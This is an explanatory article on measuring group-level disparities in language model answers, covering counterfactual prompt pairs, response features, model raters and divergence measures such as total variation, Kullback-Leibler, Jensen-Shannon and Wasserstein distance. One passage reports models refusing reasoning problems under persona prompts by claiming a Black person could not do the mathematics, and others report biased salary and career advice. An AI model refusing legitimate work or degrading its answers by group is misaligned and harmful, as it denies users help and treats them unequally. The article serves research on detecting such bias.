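# Measuring group-level disparities in language model outputs: divergence metrics, peak divergence and the choice of a fair baseline

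## What is measured when a model answers different groups differently

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. People ask these models for advice on health, law, money and work, and many prompts contain a first name, pronoun, stated nationality, dialect or other sign of a demographic group, called a group cue. Research on group-level disparities examines whether a model's answers change with the cue, and by how much.

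Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent models 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer. They held qualifications, occupation and job context fixed and varied the gender cues. In the larger of their two experiments, which used first names and matching pronouns to indicate gender, all four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The gap was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($15,915) and narrowest for Llama 3.3 70B ($1,594). The models also ranked 25 terms a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. Only wellness programs showed no significant difference.

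Each of these figures depends on several choices: which property of an answer to record, how to compare the two sets of answers, and how to summarize many comparisons in a few numbers. Calling a difference unfair also requires a premise, in this case that otherwise identical candidates should get the same advice. Many readers will accept that premise for salaries, but it is less obvious for other questions.

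### One prompt, many answers

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next and then draws one, which is called sampling. One early draw can change the rest of the answer, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, so in theory the answer never varies, but in practice it does. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this variation to the way servers process many users' requests in batches. The batch size changes with the server's load and affects the order in which the chips add up numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Testers also cannot always lower the temperature.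 According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for its model Claude Opus 5, the interface rejects any request with a non-default temperature, as it already did for Opus 4.7. Even where temperature zero is available, its answers reveal little about ordinary use, because users get the model at its ordinary setting.

One answer per group proves very little. Suppose a user named Mary and a user named John ask the same question, and the model suggests nursing to her and medicine to him. On another day, the suggestions might be reversed. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's own models, gives this example and works through the arithmetic on a similar one. A user asks for project ideas for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the model picks each reading half the time, whatever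 the user's name. A random pair of answers will then give education to the woman and engineering to the man 25% of the time, which looks like a stereotype even though the name has no effect. The reverse pair will also appear 25% of the time.

A tester needs the whole spread of answers for each group. The response feature is the property that the tester extracts from each answer, such as its sentiment, its topic or the job it recommends. The response distribution is how often each value of that feature occurs when the model answers repeatedly for one group. In the ECE case, the feature is the model's interpretation of the letters, and the distribution is 0.5 and 0.5 for both names. Estimating these distributions takes many answers. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), a study of models writing in the voice of demographic groups, used 100 for every prompt.

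Response distributions can also be sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording. When Eloundou and colleagues ran the real ECE prompt, the mix of education and engineering projects differed with the user's name. The difference disappeared when they changed "5" projects to "some" projects.

### Where the group enters the prompt

The cue can belong to the person being written about, as when a recruiter asks a model to assess a candidate's résumé or a doctor describes a patient. Fairness to that person is the older concern in research on algorithmic fairness, which developed around loans, sentencing and hiring. Eloundou and colleagues call it third-person fairness.

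The cue can also be about the user, such as the user's name. Eloundou and colleagues use the term "first-person fairness" for fairness to the user, and they argue that it fits chatbots better, since people probably use them more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. The user didn't have to mention a name in the question, because ChatGPT could store names from earlier chats. At the time of the study, it had access to the user's name in about 15% of that user's chats.

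The cue can also belong to a persona, a character the prompt tells the model to adopt. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) assigned 19 personas, such as "an Asian person", to four models and gave them reasoning problems from 24 datasets in fields such as mathematics, law and medicine. Performance fell substantially under some personas. Sometimes a model refused to answer, claiming that a Black person could not do the mathematics. Other errors came without such a statement and were harder to spot.

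What a difference between groups means depends on the task in which the cue appears. A reasoning problem has the same correct answer whoever is speaking, so a drop in accuracy under a persona is a fault. When a researcher asks a model to answer an opinion survey as a member of some group, variation between groups may be the purpose. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* looks for stereotyping in self-descriptions and social media biographies, but treats survey answers as a task where the groups ought to differ.

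The same group can be signaled in several ways. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four of them in 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice. To signal a Black user, they stored a name such as Tyrone or an explicit label in the model's memory, placed an earlier conversation with a Black user before the question, or rewrote the question in African American English ("I done had unexplained weight loss for two days"). For each prompt, they measured how much the answer changed when the cue was added. With the same kind of cue, the shifts for Black and white users were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.98. For the same group under different kinds of cue, the correlation was only about 0.66. The form of the cue thus made more difference than the group.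 A result from names may not carry over to dialect, so anyone reporting "racial bias" or its absence ought to specify which cue they used.

### Counterfactual pairs and two ideas of equal treatment

A counterfactual pair is two prompts that are the same except for the group cue. The idea is older than language models. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious applications and got 50% more callbacks for names like Emily and Greg than for names like Lakisha and Jamal.

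Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, write the pair formally. Let C be everything in the prompt that has nothing to do with demographics, let a and a′ be two values of the group attribute, and let T be a template that combines content and cue. The pair is then

x = T(C, a) and x′ = T(C, a′).

Since C and T are the same in both prompts, any systematic difference in the answers must come from the wording of the cue, but the cue may change more than the tester intended. A first name can suggest age and religion as well as gender and race, and translating a question into dialect changes words throughout it.

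There are two different things one might want from a model here. Group fairness asks for equal statistics across groups. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, define it by choosing some outcome measure M, for instance accuracy or the rate of a given recommendation, and requiring that

|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

for every two groups G and G′, where ε is the gap one is willing to tolerate. The choice of M is open, and they call it "subjective and contextual".

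Counterfactual invariance asks for the same answer when only the cue changes. Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, describe the test in everyday terms: replace the words that identify a group and see whether the response stays the same. But a model that samples will not produce the same text twice even for one group, and a letter to a woman may rightly contain different pronouns. Demir and colleagues therefore put the condition on the response feature. If H(Y) is the feature extracted from an answer Y, invariance requires, for every value h,

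P(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ P(H(Y) = h | x′).

Each value of the feature should be about as likely under one prompt as under the other. Demir and colleagues want this only where the group is irrelevant to the task, which someone has to judge before measuring.

A model can meet either condition and fail the other. For example, a hypothetical model that gives career advice to graduates and school leavers is invariant if it recommends a profession to 60% of graduates and 20% of school leavers, whatever their gender. But if three quarters of the women who use it and a quarter of the men are graduates, it will recommend a profession to 50% of the women and 30% of the men, so the group statistics differ. A second model recommends a profession to 60% of female graduates, 20% of female school leavers and 40% of men in both categories. If half of each gender are graduates, it will recommend a profession to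 40% of women and 40% of men. The group statistics are equal, but changing the gender in any single prompt changes how likely the model is to recommend a profession.

Most of the studies here use counterfactual pairs because a tester can make them at will and needs no data on who uses the model. But these pairs leave out differences in what people ask. Eloundou and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, because swapping names on a fixed prompt cannot capture the effect of groups writing in different styles or about different topics.

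### The measuring procedure

Studies tend to follow the same steps, whatever feature they measure and whatever formula they use. *Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025), for example, uses four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

The first step is to prepare the prompts. Zhong and colleagues took sentence openings from BOLD, a public collection built for bias testing, and had a language model rephrase each one five times for each group. The model under test then answered these prompts. Testers usually collect answers by sampling, but if a question has fixed options and the developer exposes the model's probabilities, they can read the distribution of answers directly.

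Next, the tester assigns each answer a value of the response feature. Zhong and colleagues converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then sorted the answers from all the groups into four clusters. An answer's cluster was its value of the response feature, and a group's response distribution was the share of its answers in each cluster.

A divergence measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more, and there are several formulas for it. Comparing four groups in pairs gives six divergences, and a study with many prompts can produce thousands. These can be summarized by the average divergence, which is the mean over all the comparisons, and the peak divergence, which is the largest. Zhong and colleagues found most values between 0.14 and 0.22, with a peak of 0.28. After they removed demographic signs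 from the prompts and combined several answers into one, the peak was 0.22.

We can't tell from the number alone whether 0.22 is large, so the last step is to compare it with a reference. The literature uses the word "baseline" here in two senses that are easy to confuse.

Part of the measured difference is the noise floor, the divergence that appears when nothing relevant to the group has changed. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only reworded a sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like an effect of gender.

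A fair baseline is a distribution that someone thinks a fair model should match. The most familiar candidate is parity, which means the same response distribution for every group. Zhong and colleagues rely on it when they read a large divergence between groups as a sign of disparate treatment. Gallegos and colleagues also define a standard under which the model's word frequencies for a group should match those in a reference dataset. They criticize many papers for assuming that output should be independent of the group without stating the values behind that assumption.

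More data will give a more precise estimate of the noise floor, but no amount of data will determine which baseline is fair. Yang and colleagues' tests detect whether a model is especially sensitive to an attribute, and do not address whether it should be.

### A running example

The later calculations use an invented example in which a model gives career advice to members of four groups, A, B, C and D. The prompts are identical except for the group cue, and each answer recommends a manual trade, an office job or a profession. The response feature is the kind of job recommended, and each row of the table shows one group's response distribution.

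| Group | Manual trade | Office job | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The model's outputs for groups A and B match exactly. Its outputs for C differ slightly from both, and its outputs for D differ substantially from the other three. The model recommends a profession to members of A three times as often as to members of D.

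The gap between A and C is more reliable when there are more answers. With 20 answers per group, the gap is a single answer that went to a trade instead of a profession, and another run might well reverse it. The same gap with 20,000 answers per group is a thousand answers, which another run is unlikely to reverse.

Parity requires all four rows to be equal, but it doesn't specify what values they should have. A model that gave every group D's row would satisfy parity as well as one that gave every group A's.

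## Turning written answers into distributions that can be compared

In the running example, groups A and B have identical rows, so the divergence between them is zero. It would still be zero if every profession the model recommended to A were surgery and every one it recommended to B were nursing, because the response feature records both as "profession". Whatever formula a tester uses, it compares only the values of the feature.

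Recording more detail doesn't always help. If the feature were the full text of each answer, two sets of long answers would have no values in common and would look completely different, even if the model wrote both for the same group. A useful feature has to treat many different texts as the same, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore.

### Probabilities of fixed answers

Questions with fixed options, such as yes or no, are the easiest to turn into distributions because nobody has to interpret any text. If the tester can read the model's probabilities directly, there is also no sampling error.

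Many short bias tests work this way. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, adapted one from a popular test collection. They gave a model an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is", and added up the probabilities that the next word would be male ("he", "his", "boy") or female ("she", "her", "girl"). This reverses the usual counterfactual pair, since the prompt names the occupation and the feature is gender. They rescaled the two sums to add up to 1, which gives p_m and p_f for each occupation, and then averaged over 40 occupations in three ways:

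- Neutrality is the mean of |p_m − p_f|, the distance from an even split.
- Skew is the mean of p_m − p_f, which is positive if the model favors male words overall.
- Stereotype is the mean of p_s − p_a, where p_s is the probability of the gender that holds most jobs in that occupation and p_a is the probability of the other one.

Half of the 40 occupations are mostly female and half are mostly male. A model that always chose each occupation's majority gender would therefore score 1 on neutrality, 1 on stereotype and 0 on skew. A model that made everyone male would also score 1 on neutrality, but 0 on stereotype and 1 on skew. The ranking of models can depend on which summary is used, even when the feature has only two values.

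Recording only a fixed answer, such as yes or no, leaves out whatever the model writes after it. If two users ask whether to apply for a promotion, the model might tell one "Yes, you're ready for it" and the other "Yes, but expect to be turned down", and both responses would count as yes.

### Sentiment scores

Open-ended text has no options to count, so the tester needs another way to give each answer a value. One early solution was a classifier, a program that sorts or scores text. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used classifiers that rate how positive a text is on a scale from 0 to 1. In the paper's opening example, OpenAI's early model GPT-2 continued "My friend is a baker, and we..." 1,000 times, then did the same for an accountant. Google's sentiment tool rated the continuations about bakers more positive.

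To express this as one number, they counted texts scoring above a cutoff as positive and averaged the gap between the two groups' positive shares over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. This average is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions, and it avoids making the result depend on a single chosen cutoff. For bakers and accountants it was 0.13, so the share of positive continuations differed by 13 percentage points when averaged over all cutoffs.

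This method can find differences that comparing averages would miss. If one group gets only lukewarm answers while another gets a mix of glowing and hostile ones, the average sentiment may be equal, but the distance will not be zero. Huang and colleagues applied the method to countries, occupations and personal names, and found considerable differences in models trained on news articles and on Wikipedia. Their automatic measures correlated strongly with human judgments.

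Sentiment captures little of an answer's content, however. "You would make an excellent nurse" and "You would make an excellent surgeon" are equally positive, but they suggest different careers. This is a bigger problem with current assistants than it was with GPT-2, because they are polite to almost everyone.

The classifier can also be biased. Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kiritchenko and Mohammad that found systematic race and gender biases across more than 200 sentiment systems. If a classifier scores a sentence lower with "she" than with "he", two groups can get different sentiment distributions from answers that differ only in their pronouns. A tester can check for this by swapping the names and pronouns in finished answers and scoring them again.

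### Topic distributions

A description can be entirely positive and still be narrow. *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. When the model played a man and was asked where he works, it described an engineer at a machinery factory who enjoys the community in his small town. When it played a queer man, it described a librarian at a community center and emphasized how inclusive the place was. A sentiment classifier would detect little negative sentiment in either answer.

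To measure this, they wrote prompts for five settings: housing, medical visits, letters of recommendation, work and everyday conversation. Some prompts gave the identity to the user and others gave it to the character that the model played. They tested models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. A language model then listed the topics in each answer, and they repeated this 50 times per answer to estimate how strongly each topic was present. The topic distribution for a group g in a setting c is the average over its n answers:

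P(t | c, g) = (1/n) Σ P(t | rᵢ),

where t is a topic and rᵢ is one answer. They compared the distributions for queer and non-queer identities with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to find out how large a divergence arises by chance.

For every model, the divergence was statistically significant in most settings. It was generally larger when the model played a character with a given identity than when it spoke to a user with that identity. In everyday conversation, Llama 3.3 70B's queer characters talked about family, holidays and jobs, but also often about acceptance, coming out and pronouns. Its other characters talked more about careers, siblings and Christmas.

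The size of this kind of divergence is hard to interpret, so it is useful to ask simpler questions too. Ghosal and colleagues also asked a model whether each text referred to the person's gender or sexuality. When the tested models played characters in everyday conversation, the answer was yes 40 to 58 percentage points more often for queer characters. When they played a supervisor talking to an employee, the gap was 2 to 13 points.

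The prompt "a queer man" mentions sexuality and "a man" does not, so the difference in topics might come from having any explicit label. A revised version of the study, with newer models, separates unmarked identities from explicitly non-queer ones. The topics for queer identities still differed significantly from those for both other groups, in every model and setting. But the explicit label did matter for some models. Ghosal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of the three groups a text was about. On housing conversations by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it correctly identified 85% of the queer texts, 38% of the explicitly non-queer ones and 33% of the unmarked ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 85%, 83% and 67%, so explicitly non-queer texts were almost as easy to identify as queer ones.

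Topic lists can also exaggerate or hide differences between answers. The frequent topics in this study include "job", "career", "profession" and "employment" as separate entries. If the style of an answer leads the labeling model to write "career" instead of "job", the divergence can grow although the subject is the same. Topic lists can also miss real differences in meaning. "I left my job to look after my family" and "My family looked after the children so I could keep my job" share the topics job and family but describe very different lives.

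### Embeddings and claim-by-claim comparison

Zhong and colleagues represented the meaning of answers as lists of numbers called embeddings. Testers often compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This can pick up differences that nobody thought to look for, because testers don't have to name topics or options in advance.

But an embedding compresses the whole answer, so it can obscure a difference in one important sentence. Two full-page replies about a job offer might be identical except that one recommends asking for $95,000 and the other $110,000. Their embeddings will be very similar and will probably fall in the same cluster, although the $15,000 difference is about as large as the widest gender gap that Born and colleagues found.

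Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, designed a method called FiSCo for this kind of case. A language model splits each answer into separate claims. For any two answers, it then checks whether each claim in one is supported by the other, contradicted by it, or neither. In the default setting, the similarity of the two answers is the share of supported claims:

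S = supported claims / all claims, counted in both directions.

If one answer makes five claims and the other makes three, and six of these eight claims have support in the opposite answer, the similarity is 6/8, or 0.75.

FiSCo does not sort the answers into categories, so it has no response distribution in the sense of the running example. It compares two sets of similarities instead. With ten answers per group, there are 100 pairs that take one answer from each group, and 90 pairs that take both from the same group (45 in each). If the group cue has no effect, an answer to a man and an answer to a woman should be about as similar as two answers to men or two to women. Xu and colleagues compare the average similarities with Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets to have different amounts of spread:

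t = (S̄_between − S̄_within) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂).

Here S̄ is the average similarity, σ² the variance and N the number of pairs, where 1 refers to pairs between groups and 2 to pairs within them. A clearly negative t means that answers are less alike across groups than within them. The within-group pairs serve as a baseline because they show how much answers vary when the group stays the same.

Xu and colleagues tested FiSCo on cases where they knew the right result. They had GPT-4o answer 82 questions for invented people, with two sets of ten answers for one person and a third set for another. A good method should find no difference between the first two sets and a difference between either of them and the third. Agreement with the known grouping was 0.70 for FiSCo, 0.67 for a measure based on shared wording, 0.65 for cosine similarity, 0.51 for a toxicity score and 0.50 for sentiment consistency.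 The toxicity score detected almost nothing because it was zero for most answers, and sentiment consistency did no better.

These results are strong evidence against relying on sentiment. They are weaker evidence for FiSCo because the invented people could differ in much more than a group cue. In one case, the woman was a recent graduate and the man was middle-aged with over ten years of experience. Advice to these two ought to be easy to tell apart, yet the best method still made many mistakes. In a separate test, people judged which of two answers was closer in meaning to a third. FiSCo's similarity measure agreed with them in 80% of 383 cases, compared with 77% for the best embedding method.

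Xu and colleagues then applied FiSCo to nine models and measured the share of prompts with a significant difference. It ranged from 5% for Claude 3 Sonnet on gender to 37% for Mistral 7B on race. With their significance threshold of 5%, about 5% of prompts can show a difference by chance, so the lowest figure may reflect no group effect.

Claims also leave out tone. "Absolutely ask for $120,000!" and "I suppose you could ask for $120,000" can both reduce to the claim that the user can ask for $120,000. By default, an answer that contradicts a claim also counts the same as one that never mentions it.

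### A language model as the rater

The features so far can show that answers differ, but most of them don't show whether the difference is harmful. Eloundou and colleagues asked a language model to judge this directly. GPT-4o first sorted real ChatGPT prompts into 66 common tasks in nine domains, such as writing a story, debugging code or giving career advice. These tasks covered about 30% of the prompts, and the final collection had 1.1 million prompts. Six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, then answered prompts for users whose names suggested different genders and races.

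GPT-4o rated each pair of answers. It was given the prompt and both answers, but not which group had received which answer. For gender, it chose among three options: giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be one, or neither would. It rated every pair twice, with the answers in both orders, because models can favor whichever option comes first.

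Some pairs will look stereotypical by chance, as with the ECE prompt. The score for a prompt x therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

h(x) = h_F(x) − h_R(x),

where h_F is how often the actual assignment of answers matches a harmful stereotype, and h_R is how often the opposite assignment would. If names have no effect, the two rates are equal and the score is zero. For GPT-4o mini, h_R was only about a tenth of h_F across the tasks, so chance can explain only a small part of the stereotypes that the rater found.

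On a random sample of chats, the gender score was below 0.1% for all six models. It was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2%. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task. Scores for race were generally lower, except for restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. Even a rate below one in a thousand can amount to many cases, because ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users at the time.

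Eloundou and colleagues also compared four of the models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Across 19 tasks chosen for their bias, the finished models' scores were between 8% and 37% of the earlier ones. The measure can therefore track changes during training.

OpenAI went on to test later models for first-person fairness. Its system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model, includes such an evaluation.

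A rater asked only about stereotypes will miss other differences between answers. If the model gives one user the correct deadline for a tax return and another user the wrong one, the rater should answer "neither", although the second user is worse off. Eloundou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o score accuracy, clarity and other aspects of quality separately, and found no significant differences by gender or race for GPT-4o mini.

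### Do model raters share the blind spots they are meant to find?

The rater was trained on much the same kind of text as the models it rates, so it may have absorbed the same assumptions. This matters in the OpenAI study because the rater isn't shown who received which answer. It can flag a pair only if it recognizes the stereotype and can infer which answer would go to whom.

Eloundou and colleagues hid the groups from the rater because of the opposite problem. When they told the rater which group had received which answer, it labeled almost any difference harmful. It often did so again after they swapped the groups, which is a contradiction.

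They checked the final version against human ratings. For gender, they chose 50 pairs of answers spanning the full range of the rater's scores and had both men and women rate them. They ran similar tests for race, with equal numbers of people from the two groups in each comparison. They also tried models from other companies as raters. The table shows how closely some of these models' ratings correlated with the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

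| Rater | Gender | Asian and white | Black and white | Hispanic and white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

GPT-4o's ratings agree well with people's for gender but poorly for Hispanic names, where the two agreed on the direction of the stereotype in only 42% of pairs. The low scores for race are therefore less reassuring than those for gender, since GPT-4o may have missed some stereotypes or seen others that people did not.

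Eloundou and colleagues conclude that raters from other model families do not agree with people substantially better. This holds for most comparisons, but Llama 3.1 405B agreed with them much better on Hispanic names. The gap could be partly luck, since the samples are small, but it suggests that some blind spots are specific to particular models. If so, adding a second rater from another company would be an inexpensive way to look for them.

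The size of the rater also matters. Ghosal and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to answer their yes-or-no questions, after examining outputs by hand. In the table, this model had the lowest agreement with people, and it belongs to the same family as some of the models they tested. Noticing that a text mentions someone's sexuality is easier than recognizing a stereotype, so the large gaps they found are probably real, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

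Such checks reveal false alarms better than misses. The overall gender score was below one in a thousand, so if the rater wrongly rated just one in every thousand pairs as harmless, the true rate could be twice the reported one. A sample of 50 pairs would be very unlikely to reveal this error. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that a model rater may miss important biases that people would find.

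Human ratings are not a perfect standard either. In one case, GPT-4o rated one of two lists of software tools as certain to contain more technical terms, while people leaned slightly toward the other list. Eloundou and colleagues suggest that the model may have had more information about the products. It also rated one of two grammar corrections as certain to use simpler language, while people were almost evenly split. Over a set of such pairs, its ratings of simplicity correlated at only 0.48 with human ratings. This weakens another of the study's results, that GPT-4o mini's answers to women used simpler language in 52.1% of pairs. GPT-4o can detect a consistent difference, but users might not notice it.

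### Short tests and realistic tasks

Even a well-validated feature describes only the task on which it was measured. Lum and colleagues examined whether their short test with "accountant is" predicts how models behave when writing longer texts. They call the longer tasks RUTEd evaluations, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects". Models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to work in a given occupation, profiles of imaginary customers for product designers, and short paragraphs for people learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts per occupation and task. The response feature was the gender of most of the pronouns in each text, and the researchers computed neutrality, skew and stereotype as before.

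They tested nine models, but GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B did not expose the probabilities that the short test requires. They ranked the other seven by the short test and by each longer task, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. The nine correlations, for three measures on three tasks, averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57.

They also checked whether a developer could use the short test to pick the least biased model. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the choice was right in three of nine cases, the rate expected from guessing. Among all seven models, it was never right.

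Results on the longer tasks did not predict one another either. The average correlation was 0.04 between stories and customer profiles, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between profiles and exercises. So the short format is not the only problem, and replacing it with one realistic task would not produce a general measure of gender bias.

With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study cannot rule out a moderate relationship. The models are also old, and the study covers only gender and occupations. Still, its results show that nobody should assume, without checking, that findings from a short test carry over to other uses.

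The wording of the prompts does not seem to explain the result. Lum and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Llama 2 models with ten versions of the short test and ten of each longer task, and the correlations across occupations remained low. The short test was also more sensitive to wording than the longer tasks. Lum and colleagues do not offer their own tasks as a replacement, because they did not validate the tasks for realism or measure any effect on readers. They write that a teacher who worries about the balance of men and women in English exercises would need to test a model on the exercises the teacher intends to use.

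## The divergence measures and what each one detects

Statisticians have many formulas for the divergence between two response distributions. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten and gives examples of distributions that approach each other under one measure but not another.

In the formulas below, P and Q are the response distributions of two groups, and p(x) and q(x) are their probabilities for an answer x. Most of the calculations compare groups A and D from the running example. The model recommends a manual trade, an office job or a profession with probabilities 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 for A, and 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 for D.

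### Total variation distance

The simplest measure adds up the differences in probability and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

For A and D this is ½ (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.30. Total variation runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. It is symmetric, so the order of the groups makes no difference.

A total variation of 30% between groups A and D means that the model would have to change 30% of the answers it gives group D to match its distribution for group A. Total variation also determines how accurately someone can guess a user's group from one answer. If the user is equally likely to belong to A or D, the best strategy is to guess D when the model recommends a manual trade and A otherwise, which is right 65% of the time. For any two equally likely groups, the best possible accuracy is 50% plus half the total variation.

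Total variation also appears in a well-known definition of individual fairness by Dwork and colleagues, which Yeo and Chen (2020) adapted to language models in *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation*. The definition requires the distance between two people's outcome distributions to be no greater than the distance between the people themselves. Total variation can measure the distance between the distributions, but the distance between the people has to come from a judgment about which people, or which prompts, are alike.

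Some authors leave out the ½, so their values are twice as large.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Kullback-Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy, uses ratios of probabilities instead of differences:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x)).

Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. The three terms from A to D are −0.264 for trades, 0.161 for office jobs and 0.475 for professions, which add up to about 0.37 bits.

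Each term reflects how strongly an answer suggests that the user belongs to one group rather than the other. Recommending a profession is three times as likely for A as for D, so it is evidence that the user belongs to A. Recommending a trade is evidence for D, so its term is negative. The divergence is the average strength of the evidence for A when the user belongs to A.

KL divergence runs from zero to infinity and is not symmetric, because the average is over the first group's answers. From D to A it also happens to be about 0.37 bits, but the two directions can differ greatly. Suppose the model never recommended a profession to D, so that its probabilities for that group were 0.60, 0.40 and 0. A single profession recommendation would then prove that the user was not in D. The ratio 0.30/0 has no finite value, and since A gets this answer 30% of the time, the divergence from A to D is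 infinite. The divergence from D to A is finite, at 0.82 bits, because each answer that D gets also has a nonzero probability for A.

Infinite values can easily arise by accident. If the true probability of a profession for D is 0.10, a sample of 20 answers has a 12% chance of never including that profession. The tester would then calculate an infinite divergence, although the true value is 0.37 bits. This is an extreme case of the estimation error that affects all these measures.

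### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each group with a mixture of the two. If M is the distribution halfway between P and Q, so that m(x) = ½ (p(x) + q(x)), then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Any answer that either group gets has a positive probability in the mixture, so neither term can be infinite. For A and D the mixture is 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, and the divergence is about 0.090 bits. The measure is symmetric and runs from 0 to 1 bit. It is the average information that one answer gives about which of two equally likely groups the user belongs to, so at 1 bit a single answer would identify the group.

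In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) chose it over Kullback-Leibler because it is symmetric. They asked five models to suggest jobs for a friend who had been laid off, and varied the friend's country and pronouns across 300,000 prompts. They also used the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared differences, which gives extra weight to large gaps. For A and D, the L2 norm is 0.37.

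A Jensen-Shannon value can look small to a reader used to other measures. For A and D, the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in the two directions is four times as large. Zhong and colleagues list total variation, symmetric Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon as alternative measures for their method. They found a peak Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.28 on a sentence-completion test and a peak symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.16 on an income-prediction test. Because the tests used different measures, the lower peak doesn't show that the model treated the groups more alike on income prediction.

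A published divergence value needs its unit, because the same measure comes in several versions. The divergence between A and D is 0.090 with base-2 logarithms and 0.062 with natural logarithms, and software that returns the square root of the base-2 value will give 0.30.

### Wasserstein-1 distance

None of the measures so far takes into account how similar the answers are in meaning. If a model always recommends "surgeon" to one group, the total variation is 1 whether it always recommends "physician" or "cleaner" to the other.

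Wasserstein-1 distance takes account of how far apart the answers are. It is the least movement that turns one distribution into the other, where moving a share of the answers costs that share times the distance it travels:

W₁(P, Q) = min E[d(X, Y)].

Here d is the distance between two answers, X comes from P and Y from Q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. If the answers lie on a line, there is an easier formula:

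W₁(P, Q) = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx,

where F(x) and G(x) are the shares of each group's answers at or below x. This is the quantity that Huang and colleagues calculated for sentiment when they averaged the gap over all cutoffs.

To apply it to the running example, we have to put the three kinds of job in order. Suppose trades come first, then office jobs, then professions, each one step from the next. The share of trades differs by 0.30 between A and D, and the combined share of trades and office jobs differs by 0.20. The distance is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.5, so answers have to move half a step on average.

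The Wasserstein distance is symmetric and ranges from zero to the largest distance between any two answers. It is undefined unless the answers have an ordering or a distance between them. Salaries and sentiment scores have one because they are numbers, but for jobs the tester has to choose it, and a ranking that places electricians below office clerks is open to dispute. A tester who prefers not to rank the jobs can put every pair one unit apart. The Wasserstein distance is then 0.30, the same as total variation.

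*Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) notes that the Wasserstein distance is at most the total variation times the largest distance between answers. Within that limit, the same Wasserstein distance can occur with very different total variations. If a model tells every man to ask for $100,000 and every woman to ask for $99,500, the Wasserstein distance is $500 and the total variation is 1, because the two groups share no answers. If it instead tells everyone to ask for $100,000, except for 1% of women, whom it tells to ask for $50,000, the Wasserstein distance is still $500 but the total variation is 0.01. The Wasserstein distance reflects the amount of money, and the total variation reflects the share of answers affected. Neither measure alone shows whether many people lost a little or a few lost a lot.

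### Maximum mean discrepancy

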